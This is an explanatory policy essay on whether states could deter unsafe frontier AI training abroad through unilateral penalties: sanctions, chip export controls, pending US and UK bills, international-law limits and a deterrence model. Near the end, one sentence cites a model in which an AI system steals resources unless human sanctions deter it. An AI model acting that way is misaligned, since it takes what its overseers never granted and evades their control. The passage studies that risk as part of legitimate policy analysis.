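# Unilateral penalties on foreign AI developers: would they deter unsafe training abroad?

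## What are unilateral penalties on foreign AI developers, and who has proposed them?

A unilateral penalty is a punishment or restriction that one state imposes on a foreign person or company under its own law, without an international mandate. Familiar examples are frozen bank accounts, visa bans, refusals to sell certain goods, and fines for breaking a market's rules. The idea comes up in AI policy because the worst accidents that people fear from advanced AI would cross borders, but a government can't regulate companies abroad the way it can regulate companies on its own soil.

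Caution at home may also gain little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that favours a worldwide halt. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. Senator Bernie Sanders cited this remark in the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Penalties are one way to make the others pause, or at least make it expensive for them to continue.

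Suppose a laboratory in country A begins a large training run without having outside testers examine its previous model. Country B's law bars anyone from training a model of that size until those tests are done, but country A has no such rule. B's inspectors cannot enter the laboratory, and no court in B can halt the run.

The laboratory is a frontier developer, a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. B considers its work unsafe training, which means training a frontier model in breach of a stated safety rule, such as a capability limit, a containment requirement or, as here, a duty to test. Stating the rule matters because a developer can only follow a rule it knows about, and A's government will want to know which rule its laboratory broke.

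B still has a good deal within reach, because frontier developers depend on goods, money and people from many countries:

- Assets. If the laboratory keeps money in B's banks, B can impose blocking sanctions, an order that freezes a person's assets within a state's reach and forbids its citizens and companies to deal with that person.
- Chips. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom nobody may supply US-controlled goods, software and technology without a licence. Its foreign direct product rule extends export controls to goods that factories abroad make with US technology or equipment, so a chip that never touches American soil can still fall under them.
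- Cloud services. Some developers rent processors instead of buying them. B can forbid its own cloud companies to serve the laboratory.
- Customers. B can fine the laboratory over what it sells in B, or shut it out of the market.
- Travel and staff. B can refuse visas to the laboratory's managers and forbid its own nationals to work there. Senator Josh Hawley took the latter route in S. 321, a bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) to prohibit US persons from advancing AI capabilities within China. It would bind Americans, and a Chinese laboratory would feel it only through the loss of their work.
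- Third parties. Secondary sanctions penalise outsiders, such as a bank or cloud company in country C, for dealing with a sanctioned person.

How much these penalties hurt a laboratory depends on what it needs from B. A developer with chips made in its own country, domestic customers and no accounts abroad has little to lose.

Some of these measures also stretch B's authority further than others. When B tells its own chipmakers whom they may supply, it governs people in B, even though the restriction hurts developers in A. When B fines the laboratory for the training run itself, or indicts its director, it claims extraterritorial jurisdiction, which is the authority to apply its law to conduct outside its territory. A's government may well resent both kinds of measure, and it can respond with counter-measures. In the broad sense, a counter-measure is any step that the penalised state takes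 in return (international lawyers also use the word in a narrower sense). One example is a blocking statute, which forbids a state's own companies to comply with specified foreign sanctions.

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop an act before it begins, and compellence is pressure meant to end or reverse an act already under way. If B's parliament writes its sanctions law in the sixth week of the run, it is too late to deter that run, and it must persuade the laboratory to abandon something it has already partly paid for. With a standing power, meaning a legal power to penalise that exists before any offence, the laboratory can consider the penalty while it is still planning. Sanctions that arrive after the model is finished can only warn whoever is planning the next run.

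### Four reasons to penalise a foreign developer

Governments already penalise foreign AI companies, but mostly for something other than unsafe training.

One such reason is theft of technology. US officials worry in particular about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. They call it a "distillation attack" when a company does it covertly and at scale. S. 5252, a bill of August 2026 that PolicySoup lists in *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design*, is aimed at foreign adversaries that extract key technical features of closed American models. Another reason is military links, where B withholds chips because the laboratory supplies A's armed forces or might do so.

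Developers can also be fined for breaking the rules of a market they sell in, as under the European Union's AI Act. Hawley's S. 2938 proposes such fines in the United States. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with a federal evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Under that wording, a French or Chinese developer could be fined for offering its model to American customers without complying, but it would not break the deployment ban by training the model at home and keeping it there.

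The remaining case is unsafe training, where the record is thinnest. Evidence from the other three cases can't simply fill the gap, because the cases differ in what a developer gives up by obeying and in who can see whether it has obeyed. A developer selling in a regulated market can obey by dropping a feature, and the regulator can buy the product and check. Dropping the feature shows that the developer valued access to the market more, but not that it would give up a training run that might put it ahead of every rival. In a distillation case, the victim is in B and has records of who queried its model. A training run takes place inside a data centre in A, where it may be lawful and the state may be helping to pay for it.

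Failed penalties over other issues are also an imperfect guide to whether safety penalties would work. Suppose that years of chip controls imposed over military links leave a Chinese laboratory's conduct unchanged. The laboratory may never have had a way to get the chips back, since it cannot stop being a Chinese company under Chinese law. A laboratory penalized for skipping safety tests could escape the penalty by running them. A poor record on military links would therefore be discouraging for advocates of safety penalties, but not conclusive.

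### Two bills from Senator Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

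In the one-page summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose penalties for "any person or entity" that tries to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause. People would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The summary leaves open whether "any person or entity" includes a company that trains wholly abroad. Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, describes a ban on development in the United States and mentions two more sanctions: loss of authorization to operate, and forfeiture of intellectual property and assets involved in a violation. Even if the bill did cover foreigners, some of these penalties would affect the laboratory in A more than others. The United States can withdraw an authorization only from a company that has one or wants one. It can seize assets within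 its reach, but it cannot dissolve a company that exists under another country's law. A prison term would worry a foreign director mainly if she plans to travel.

The part of the bill that clearly concerns other countries is a declaration of policy. Sanders and Casar would commit the United States to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. In their summary, they don't attach a foreign offence or a scale of penalties to this commitment. A president who shared their aims could use it as a reason to create a standing power, but a laboratory in A that read it today could not work out what penalty a given training run would bring.

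The sponsors have also described what they would ban in two ways. Their one-page summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. A developer that stopped at human level would violate the summary's version of the ban, but would violate the press release's version only if its system could also disempower humanity. A court can resolve such ambiguity for an American company, but it is a bigger problem when the threat is meant to deter a developer abroad that has no regulator to ask.

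None of this is likely to become law soon. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

Sanders had already proposed a stricter measure. The data-centre bill, which he introduced as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes certain protective laws. Section 4 would order the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export, re-export or in-country transfer of computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, and to any person in such a country, if the hardware is for an AI data centre or for training or deploying AI models at scale. The prohibition would cover hardware including semiconductors, networking equipment and data storage, and Section 4 provides for no waivers.

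This comes closer to a standing power against dangerous AI abroad than the later bill's declaration of policy does, but its trigger is odd because it depends on a country's laws rather than on how each laboratory behaves. If a country lacks the required laws, all its laboratories lose their American chips, including the most careful. Once the country has those laws, even a reckless laboratory keeps its supply for as long as the country's own authorities let it. All of the pressure therefore falls on the government, and a laboratory cannot improve its position by training more safely, though it could perhaps do so by lobbying its legislature.

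The laws A would need are also only partly about safety. One must provide for government review and approval of AI products before release, but this does not regulate training. Others must spread the economic gains of AI to workers, protect electricity customers and the climate, give local communities a veto over data centres, and ensure that data centres create union jobs and receive no public subsidies. On a strict reading of "comparable", a country that licensed every frontier training run but subsidised its data centres would not qualify. S. 4214 is better understood as an attempt to get other countries to adopt a whole programme of AI regulation in return for access to chips.

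### A British bill that stops at the border

The British proposal has much heavier penalties but a much narrower reach. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the MP Alex Sobel presented a bill of the same name in September 2026. The clause numbers below refer to ControlAI's draft.

The draft defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage British national security by neutralising, circumventing or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing one intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk, would be an offence (clause 7). So would working on automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out AI development with material autonomy (clauses 6 and 14). Under clause 17 an individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million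 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. The court would also have to order the model's weights, code and hardware to be forfeited and, unless it needed them as evidence, destroyed.

Under Clause 38, a person commits an offence only if the activities take place in the United Kingdom, and activities carried out wholly abroad are not an offence. The laboratory in A could therefore train any AI system in its own country without committing an offence.

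ControlAI's draft Act could apply to some foreign developers, because it counts activities as British if "a substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the country. A foreign developer that rented a large share of its processors from a British data centre, or ran much of the project from a London office, could come within the Act, and its fine would then be based on its worldwide turnover. The Act would also cover anyone who directs or materially influences the British part of a project from overseas. This gives a foreign developer a reason to behave safely in Britain or to leave, and the draft contains no penalty for leaving.

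There is a similar gap in the emergency powers. Under clause 29, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity when one of its systems nears a dangerous level of skill at, say, cyberattack. The clause has no territorial limit of its own, but the penalty for disobeying is a criminal charge, and clause 38 limits criminal charges to domestic cases, so the laboratory in A would face no penalty for ignoring an order. For activity abroad that looks likely to produce superintelligence, clause 34 requires the government to keep plans ready, which must cover the armed forces, the intelligence services and the sharing of information with allies. A foreign developer could not tell from these crisis plans what would happen to it, particularly as ministers would publish only a summary.

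ControlAI relies on a treaty to reach the rest of the world. Clause 32 would oblige the government to seek a worldwide prohibition, and the treaty should let its parties adopt measures, "individually or collectively", to induce other states to join. A measure that one state took alone against a non-member would closely resemble a unilateral penalty, but it would aim to get the non-member's government to join the treaty, regardless of whether a particular laboratory had trained a particular model safely.

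### A treaty with sanctions attached

Scher and colleagues start from a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The coalition would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit. Because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, the coalition would also track the chips and ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

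Even if the thresholds are debatable, a developer can check its plans against a number. That makes them a far better basis for penalties than "superintelligence", which nobody can measure in advance.

Penalties would apply at three points. A state that hesitates to join the coalition would be offered benefits, such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and might face economic sanctions if those didn't persuade it. States that stay out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a rogue actor worked towards superintelligence anyway, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to other means of disrupting or impeding the project, depending on how things developed.

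Of the four proposals, only this one clearly attaches penalties to dangerous development in another country, though the penalties are not quite unilateral. Members would have agreed to the terms under which they could be sanctioned. A state outside the coalition would not have, so to it the sanctions would look much like any foreign government's, except that more governments would be imposing them. The political will for the agreement does not yet exist, according to the proposal itself. None of the four proposals has been adopted.

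### Protection, leverage or provocation

Supporters favour penalties for different reasons, and some see them as protection until a treaty exists. They argue that if B withholds chips, the laboratory in A trains more slowly and B gains time, whether or not the laboratory's leaders change their minds. Export controls can therefore protect B without deterring anybody, which is a reason to judge them separately from fines and threats. The commitment in the Sanders–Casar bill, which lists export controls alongside international agreements, fits this view fairly well.

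Others value a penalty mainly because B can offer to lift it in exchange for A's signature, as in clause 32 of the British draft and in the MIRI plan for reluctant states. The two aims conflict to some degree. A government that relies on chip controls for its safety will not want to bargain them away, and B cannot bargain with a penalty that nobody expects it to lift.

Opponents think penalties would provoke the penalised developer's government, which may see them as an attempt to hold back a competitor, retaliate in kind and come to regard talk of AI safety as a cover for rivalry. The MIRI draft endorses sanctions but lends this worry some support. Scher and colleagues treat the United States and China as indispensable to any agreement and write that their strategic interests "must be accommodated"; sanctions come afterwards and fall mostly on other countries. If the United States penalised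 a Chinese laboratory today, it would be imposing sanctions before reaching an agreement, and would antagonise a government the plan cannot work without.

Supporters can reply that Beijing already assumes Washington wants to slow it down, so one more penalty would change little. They can also point out that Sanders and ControlAI would both restrict their own countries' developers first. A government that has already shut down dangerous training at home is harder to accuse of using safety as a pretext for penalties abroad.

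## Which laws already let a government penalise a foreign AI developer?

None of the four proposals is in force, but the United States could already impose heavy sanctions on a foreign laboratory. Congress has given the executive several broad powers over foreign companies, and officials can use most of them without going to court or warning the target. However, American law has no safety rule for officials to enforce with these powers. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys eleven areas of US law for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, and concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier training "would almost certainly require new legislation".

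The laboratory in country A skipped outside tests before its new training run, but it has stolen nothing, has no military customers and has broken no law of its own country. It is therefore a useful test of whether the US government could penalise a foreign developer for the training alone.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The Commerce Department can put a foreign party on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities that harm US national security or foreign policy interests. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the US law and policy journal Just Security, calls this a relatively low threshold.

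A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides which companies to list. It can add a company by majority vote, but removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a listed laboratory's written request for removal.

A listed laboratory keeps its bank accounts but may have little chance of getting a licence to buy American goods, because the US Commerce Department can announce in advance that it will presume against granting one.

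For some companies, the foreign direct product rule makes the loss much greater. Most versions of the rule have three tests: what the product is, what American technology or equipment went into making it, and who will receive it. The version for advanced computing, for example, covers only chips above certain performance levels. For companies with certain footnotes on the Entity List, the government drops the first test. An ordinary product from a foreign factory can then fall under the rule just because the factory uses equipment derived from controlled American technology.

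A listed laboratory can still get around the restrictions. Just Security describes Chinese developers that rented American chips through intermediaries, trained in South-East Asian data centres or set up new subsidiaries that were not on the list. Commerce wrote an Affiliates Rule to extend restrictions automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the administration issued rules on 16 November against remote access to advanced US chips and servers. These rules should make renting harder.

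Commerce could probably list the laboratory in A for unsafe training alone. "Foreign policy interests" is a broad phrase, and the government has already used it to list companies over human-rights abuses. When one of them sued, in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the listing. The court read the export statute broadly, though it ruled only on a request for interim relief. Officials would have to explain how the missing tests endanger American interests, but they would not need a new statute.

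The laboratory would learn of the safety rule only when it was punished for breaking it. Commerce could solve this problem by amending its regulations, which already give examples of conduct that can lead to listing. If it added training above a stated size without outside tests, the general power would work as a standing power against unsafe training. A later administration could delete the example as easily as Commerce had added it.

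### Blocking sanctions by emergency order

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American blocking sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, and the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. An executive order then sets out what conduct is punishable. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) usually picks the targets, often with the State Department.

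Blocking also extends to companies in which blocked persons together own at least half. The laboratory can petition OFAC to be removed from the list, arguing that the evidence was wrong or that circumstances have changed. It can also offer remedies, such as a reorganisation or the resignation of particular managers. This option suits a safety penalty fairly well, since a laboratory could offer to run the missing tests.

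No existing order clearly covers the laboratory in A. Executive Order 13694, on cyber sanctions, covers the theft of economic resources by computer, and according to Just Security it might cover distillation. Training a model on your own chips with your own data is not theft, so the President would have to declare a new emergency and issue a new order.

Just Security proposes such an order for distillation, and much of its design would carry over to an order on unsafe training. The President could begin by forbidding American cloud companies to supply training capacity to a particular laboratory, then block individual executives and engineers, and block the whole laboratory only if its conduct did not change. The order could specify a training threshold and a testing duty, which would give developers notice.

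But an emergency order is a weak basis for a permanent rule. It lapses unless the President renews the emergency each year, and a successor can revoke it. The President would also have to call untested training abroad an extraordinary threat while American companies might lawfully be doing the same at home. Congress has also exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA. Federal courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they halted the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer that publishes its models for free download might make the same argument.

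### Theft and military ties

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act applies much more narrowly. It covers foreigners who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" of Americans since 5 January 2023, in State Department wording quoted by Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The theft must also pose a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy. People who give significant support to the theft can also be penalised.

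Sanctions are mandatory once the President identifies a company that meets these conditions, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) also explains. The President must choose at least five from a list of twelve, which includes an asset freeze, export restrictions, limits on bank loans and a ban on American investment. He may waive them in the national interest. He may end them if he certifies to Congress that the company has stopped, or taken verifiable steps to stop, and has given reliable assurances about its future conduct.

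The statute does not require the government to give the target a hearing before imposing sanctions. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor sanctioned in October 2026, complained that the government had not contacted it first and said it was trying to get the sanctions lifted through talks, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

Unsafe training alone cannot satisfy this trigger, however reckless it is. Distillation might not satisfy it either, because according to Just Security it is an open question whether a model's outputs are trade secrets. Still, a safety law would do well to copy the statute's exit clause, which specifies what the target must do to have the penalties lifted and lets Congress see whether the President has applied the test.

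Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Defense Department to list Chinese military companies, based more on their status than their conduct. The list covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and either belong to or act for the Chinese military, or contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", the state policy of sharing technology between the military and civilian sectors. Listing does not freeze a company's assets, but it restricts sales to the Department, under rules that take effect in stages in 2026 and 2027, and may deter investors and partners. A company can ask the Department to remove it from the list, or sue.

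The Section 1260H list is for Chinese military companies, so a laboratory with no military connection does not belong on it, whatever models it trains, and a French laboratory could not qualify. Congress would have to replace the listing criteria to use Section 1260H for AI safety.

### The British model

Britain's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers make regulations that describe the conduct they want to penalise. They may do this for several purposes, including national security and foreign policy objectives. Regulations that do not implement a UN decision lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Once regulations are made, a minister can designate anyone they have reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in that conduct.

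Designation can bring an asset freeze, a travel ban and trade restrictions. The target can ask the minister to revoke the designation and, if that fails, go to court.

Unsafe training would easily fit the Act's purposes, but ministers would need to make new regulations. The cyber sanctions regulations of 2020 are a close precedent. They cover people involved in cyber activity that undermines the security or prosperity of Britain or another country. AI regulations on the same pattern could set a training limit, a containment requirement or a duty to test. Parliament would have voted on them, and a developer in A could read them before starting a training run.

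The Act would also fill part of the gap in ControlAI's draft bill, under which training wholly abroad is not an offence, because sanctions do not require one. Everyone in Britain, and British persons elsewhere, would have to stop dealing with the laboratory, but a foreign bank acting abroad would not. Many frontier developers could probably manage without British money, suppliers or staff more easily than without American chips.

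### Two bills on distillation

Two bills in Congress come closer to a standing penalty for a defined kind of AI development: the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) and the Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252, the BLADE Act). Both begin with nearly identical findings that extracting the capabilities of closed American models threatens national security and gives foreign adversaries a short cut, and that the government should "identify, punish, and deter" it. Both also treat training on another model's outputs with the owner's permission as legitimate research.

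The offence is a "model extraction attack", which means taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, while evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms of service that forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the activity, from coordinated accounts, or from timing that matches another model's development schedule. China and Russia are named as countries of concern, but the definitions also cover any foreign person who carries out an attack, so a Canadian company could be penalised.

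Within 180 days of enactment, officials would have to identify who has carried out such attacks. They would then publish a list of attackers, keep looking for new ones and set up a confidential channel for American companies to report them.

The bills differ in what happens next. Under H.R. 8283, the interagency committee must vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, but it can vote no. The President may also block their property but does not have to. The Entity List vote covers only attacks after the first assessment is complete, so a company gets a chance to stop. The bill contains no waiver, but there is little need for one because the sanctions are optional.

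The Senate's BLADE Act would require Commerce to add the attackers to the Entity List and the President to block their property, for past attacks as well as new ones. The President could waive either penalty only after certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest and explaining why. Doing nothing is therefore easier under the House bill, which doesn't require the President to justify leniency in writing.

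These bills would give the government new duties more than new powers. The administration evidently believes it can already act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert distillation becomes intellectual-property theft, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Neither bill is close to becoming law on its own. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version to the U.S. House of Representatives as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).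 The revised version would put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department, but would still leave the sanctions optional. Many such amendments never get a vote.

The U.S. Senate referred the BLADE Act to its Banking Committee on 5 August. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is a co-sponsor, according to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office. In mid-November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described the China provisions in the Senate's defence bill, naming three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment but neither distillation bill. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Five days later, the House Homeland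 Security Committee (2026) published a report that recommends imposing costs on illicit extraction.

The BLADE Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Two of the bill's four original sponsors are Democrats, so a reintroduced version might be no less likely to pass.

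The drafter of a safety law could borrow these bills' deadline for identifying offenders, public list and confidential reporting channel, as well as the BLADE Act's mandatory penalties with a waiver. The inference clause could also help if officials had to judge an undeclared training run from chip purchases or electricity use.

A law against unsafe training would have to create a new offence. A distillation attacker breaks an American company's terms of service, but a laboratory that trains alone on its own machines has agreed to no such terms, so a public authority would have to write the rule. Neither bill says what an attacker must do to have its sanctions lifted, so the attacker would have to use the ordinary Entity List and OFAC procedures. That omission would be serious in a safety law, which aims to get the laboratory to run the tests.

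### How far a state may regulate conduct abroad

Even a well-drafted American or British law would face the objection that only A should regulate training in A. Customary international law requires a recognised link between a state and the conduct it regulates. The most familiar link is territory. Nationality allows a state to bind its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Under the effects principle, a state may regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect inside its borders. The protective principle covers acts by foreigners abroad, such as spying on a state or counterfeiting its currency, that are directed against its security or a few other vital interests.

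The United States can rely on territory and nationality as grounds for jurisdiction when it forbids its own chipmakers to supply a foreign AI laboratory or freezes an account in New York. A fine for the training run itself would have to rest on the run's effects in America or on the protection of vital American interests. Both grounds fit awkwardly, because a model that stays in its data centre has had no effect in America yet, and a careless developer is not directing anything at American security.

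Supporters could answer that a state need not wait for a foreseeable catastrophe to happen before it acts. That argument would be stronger for a rule tied to a specific danger, such as a model's ability to attack foreign power grids, than for a rule that penalised developers for every training run above a certain size.

The foreign direct product rule is the hardest case among the powers in use today, because it restricts what a foreign factory may sell to a foreign customer. Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, made drives in Singapore that were under no special control. But some of the machines it used to make them derived from controlled American technology, so its sales to Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, broke the rule. The US Commerce Department fined Seagate $300 million in 2023.

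Critics accept that a state may stop military goods from reaching a hostile army. They object to the Entity List version of the rule, which can cover robot vacuum cleaners and old laptops that the US government lets almost anyone else buy. They argue that national security is a pretext when the product is harmless and its connection to America is a machine that helped to make another machine. They also point out that the US government suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare-earth exports, which makes it look like a bargaining chip in a trade dispute.

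The United States defends these controls under the protective principle, saying that it needs them to counter threats such as weapons proliferation and that who receives a product can matter as much as what it is. The export statute expressly covers re-exports by foreign persons, at least for items already subject to US jurisdiction. Trade treaties also let each member decide largely for itself what its essential security requires. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel accepted that discretion but held that members must use it in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security interests.

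The critics seem too quick to infer that the suspended Affiliates Rule was a sham, since governments also trade away real security measures in arms-control talks. Their complaint about harmless products is harder to answer, but a safety law could largely avoid it by keeping the product test and restricting only advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and computing services.

A foreign government that thinks the United States has exceeded the limits of international law has few places to challenge it. The International Court of Justice would need American consent to hear the case. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has no judges because the United States has blocked appointments, so the United States could stall an adverse ruling by appealing. American courts usually defer to the executive on national security. In practice, the limits of international law matter mainly because other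 governments invoke them when they refuse to cooperate or pass laws in response.

The table sets out the powers and the two pending bills.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What the target loses | Way off the list | Does unsafe training alone suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, with foreign direct product rule | Activity contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or a significant risk of it | Interagency committee, by majority | US-controlled items; for some companies, many foreign-made goods too | Written request; unanimous committee vote | Probably; a published rule would give notice |
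| IEEPA blocking sanctions | Conduct defined in an order under a declared emergency | President, then usually Treasury | Property within US reach; dealings with Americans | Petition to Treasury, with remedies if useful | Only under a new emergency order |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Significant theft of US trade secrets, or support for it | President | At least five sanctions from a menu of twelve | President certifies that the conduct has stopped or is stopping, with assurances | No; needs a new statute |
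| Section 1260H list | Chinese military company operating in the US | Defense Department | Defence sales; reputation | Request to the Department, or lawsuit | No; needs a new statute |
| UK Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 | Suspected involvement in conduct defined by regulations | Minister, under regulations before Parliament | Assets in the UK, travel, trade | Request to minister, then court | Only under new regulations |
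| H.R. 8283 (pending) | Model extraction attack | Interagency committee; President | Possible Entity List entry and asset freeze | Nothing specific in the bill | No; needs a new offence |
| BLADE Act, S. 5252 (pending) | Model extraction attack | Commerce identifies; penalties then mandatory | Entity List entry and asset freeze | Presidential waiver; otherwise nothing specific | No; needs a new offence |

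## How would the threat of a penalty change a developer's decision?

A government with all the legal powers it needs may still fail to deter a foreign laboratory. Before a training run, the laboratory will consider how likely it is to get caught, whether the government would follow through, and how much a penalty would hurt. It can then compare the expected loss with what it would gain by breaking the rule. Its home government may also cover some of the loss, help that a domestic offender can rarely expect.

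Suppose the laboratory in country A is deciding whether to skip outside tests before its next large run. Five quantities matter:

- B is the gain from training unsafely instead of safely, such as the months saved and the customers won in those months.
- p is the chance that the penalising state detects the breach.
- q is the chance that it then imposes the penalty.
- L is the loss that the penalty causes.
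- s is the share of that loss that the laboratory's own state makes good.

The threat deters the laboratory if

p × q × L × (1 − s) > B

In an invented example, skipping the tests is worth $2 billion to a developer, the penalty would cost it $6 billion, and the chance of detection is 50%.

| Chance of enforcement (q) | Share made good (s) | Expected loss | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|---|
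| 0.4 | 0 | $1.2 billion | Skips the tests |
| 0.8 | 0 | $2.4 billion | Runs the tests |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | $1.2 billion | Skips the tests |

The penalty is the same size in all three rows. The first threat fails because the laboratory doubts that the government will carry it out. With these figures, the tests become worthwhile only if q exceeds two-thirds. In the last row, the home state cancels the threat's effect by promising to cover half the loss, though any share above one-sixth would be enough.

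All these numbers are the laboratory's own estimates, so a satellite raises p, and a president's determination raises q, only if the laboratory knows about them. The inequality also treats a 40% chance of losing $6 billion as just as bad as a certain loss of $2.4 billion. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $6 billion might fear the gamble more than the certain loss, while a founder who expects only one chance to build the most important technology in history might fear it less.

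The same test is much more encouraging for ordinary regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to a data-protection statute with fines in Indian rupees. In its illustrative figures, a company pays 10 crore rupees a year to comply (a crore is ten million), and risks a fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore if it doesn't. Complying is cheaper on average as long as the chance that a breach occurs, is detected and is punished is above about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator should worry about its capacity to detect violations, because the fines are already large enough.

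For the laboratory in A, the gain is a third of the possible loss instead of one thirty-fifth, so the combined chance has to be above one in three. That may be achievable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause between two AI powers and finds that, in one example, a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter a secret advance. But a country that tried anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, so a detection rate high enough to discourage attempts can still be a poor defence against an actual attempt.

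The speed of a penalty matters as well as its probability. In Gan's model, the victim of a secret advance during a pause must respond before the cheat reaches the frontier. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. A nine-month investigation would finish in time at the start of the pause but too late two years in.

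### Would the government go through with it?

The laboratory can estimate q by putting itself in the government's position. Sanctions cost the country that imposes them: its chipmakers lose sales, and its exporters may suffer retaliation. A penalising state will therefore act only if

its gain from penalising + the political cost of not enforcing > its own economic loss + expected retaliation

Penalizing a laboratory benefits the government partly by weakening the laboratory and warning other developers. But a penalty can't undo training that has already finished, so the government may be less willing to impose the penalty than it was to threaten it. A laboratory that foresees this will ignore the threat.

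*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models the same problem with humans threatening sanctions against an AI system that might steal resources. Reasoning backwards from the last move shows that the system steals only if the sanctions would hurt the humans more than the theft does. A government facing a foreign laboratory has a similar choice, but it wants to prevent a risk of disaster, which is harder than theft to compare with lost exports.

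Suppose, again with invented figures, that imposing the penalty is worth $2.5 billion to a government. Doing so would lose it $3 billion in trade and carry an even chance of retaliation costing $4 billion, so the expected cost is $5 billion. Imposing the penalty would therefore leave the government $2.5 billion worse off. If the embarrassment of backing down is equivalent to losing $1 billion, the government backs down because that is the smaller loss.

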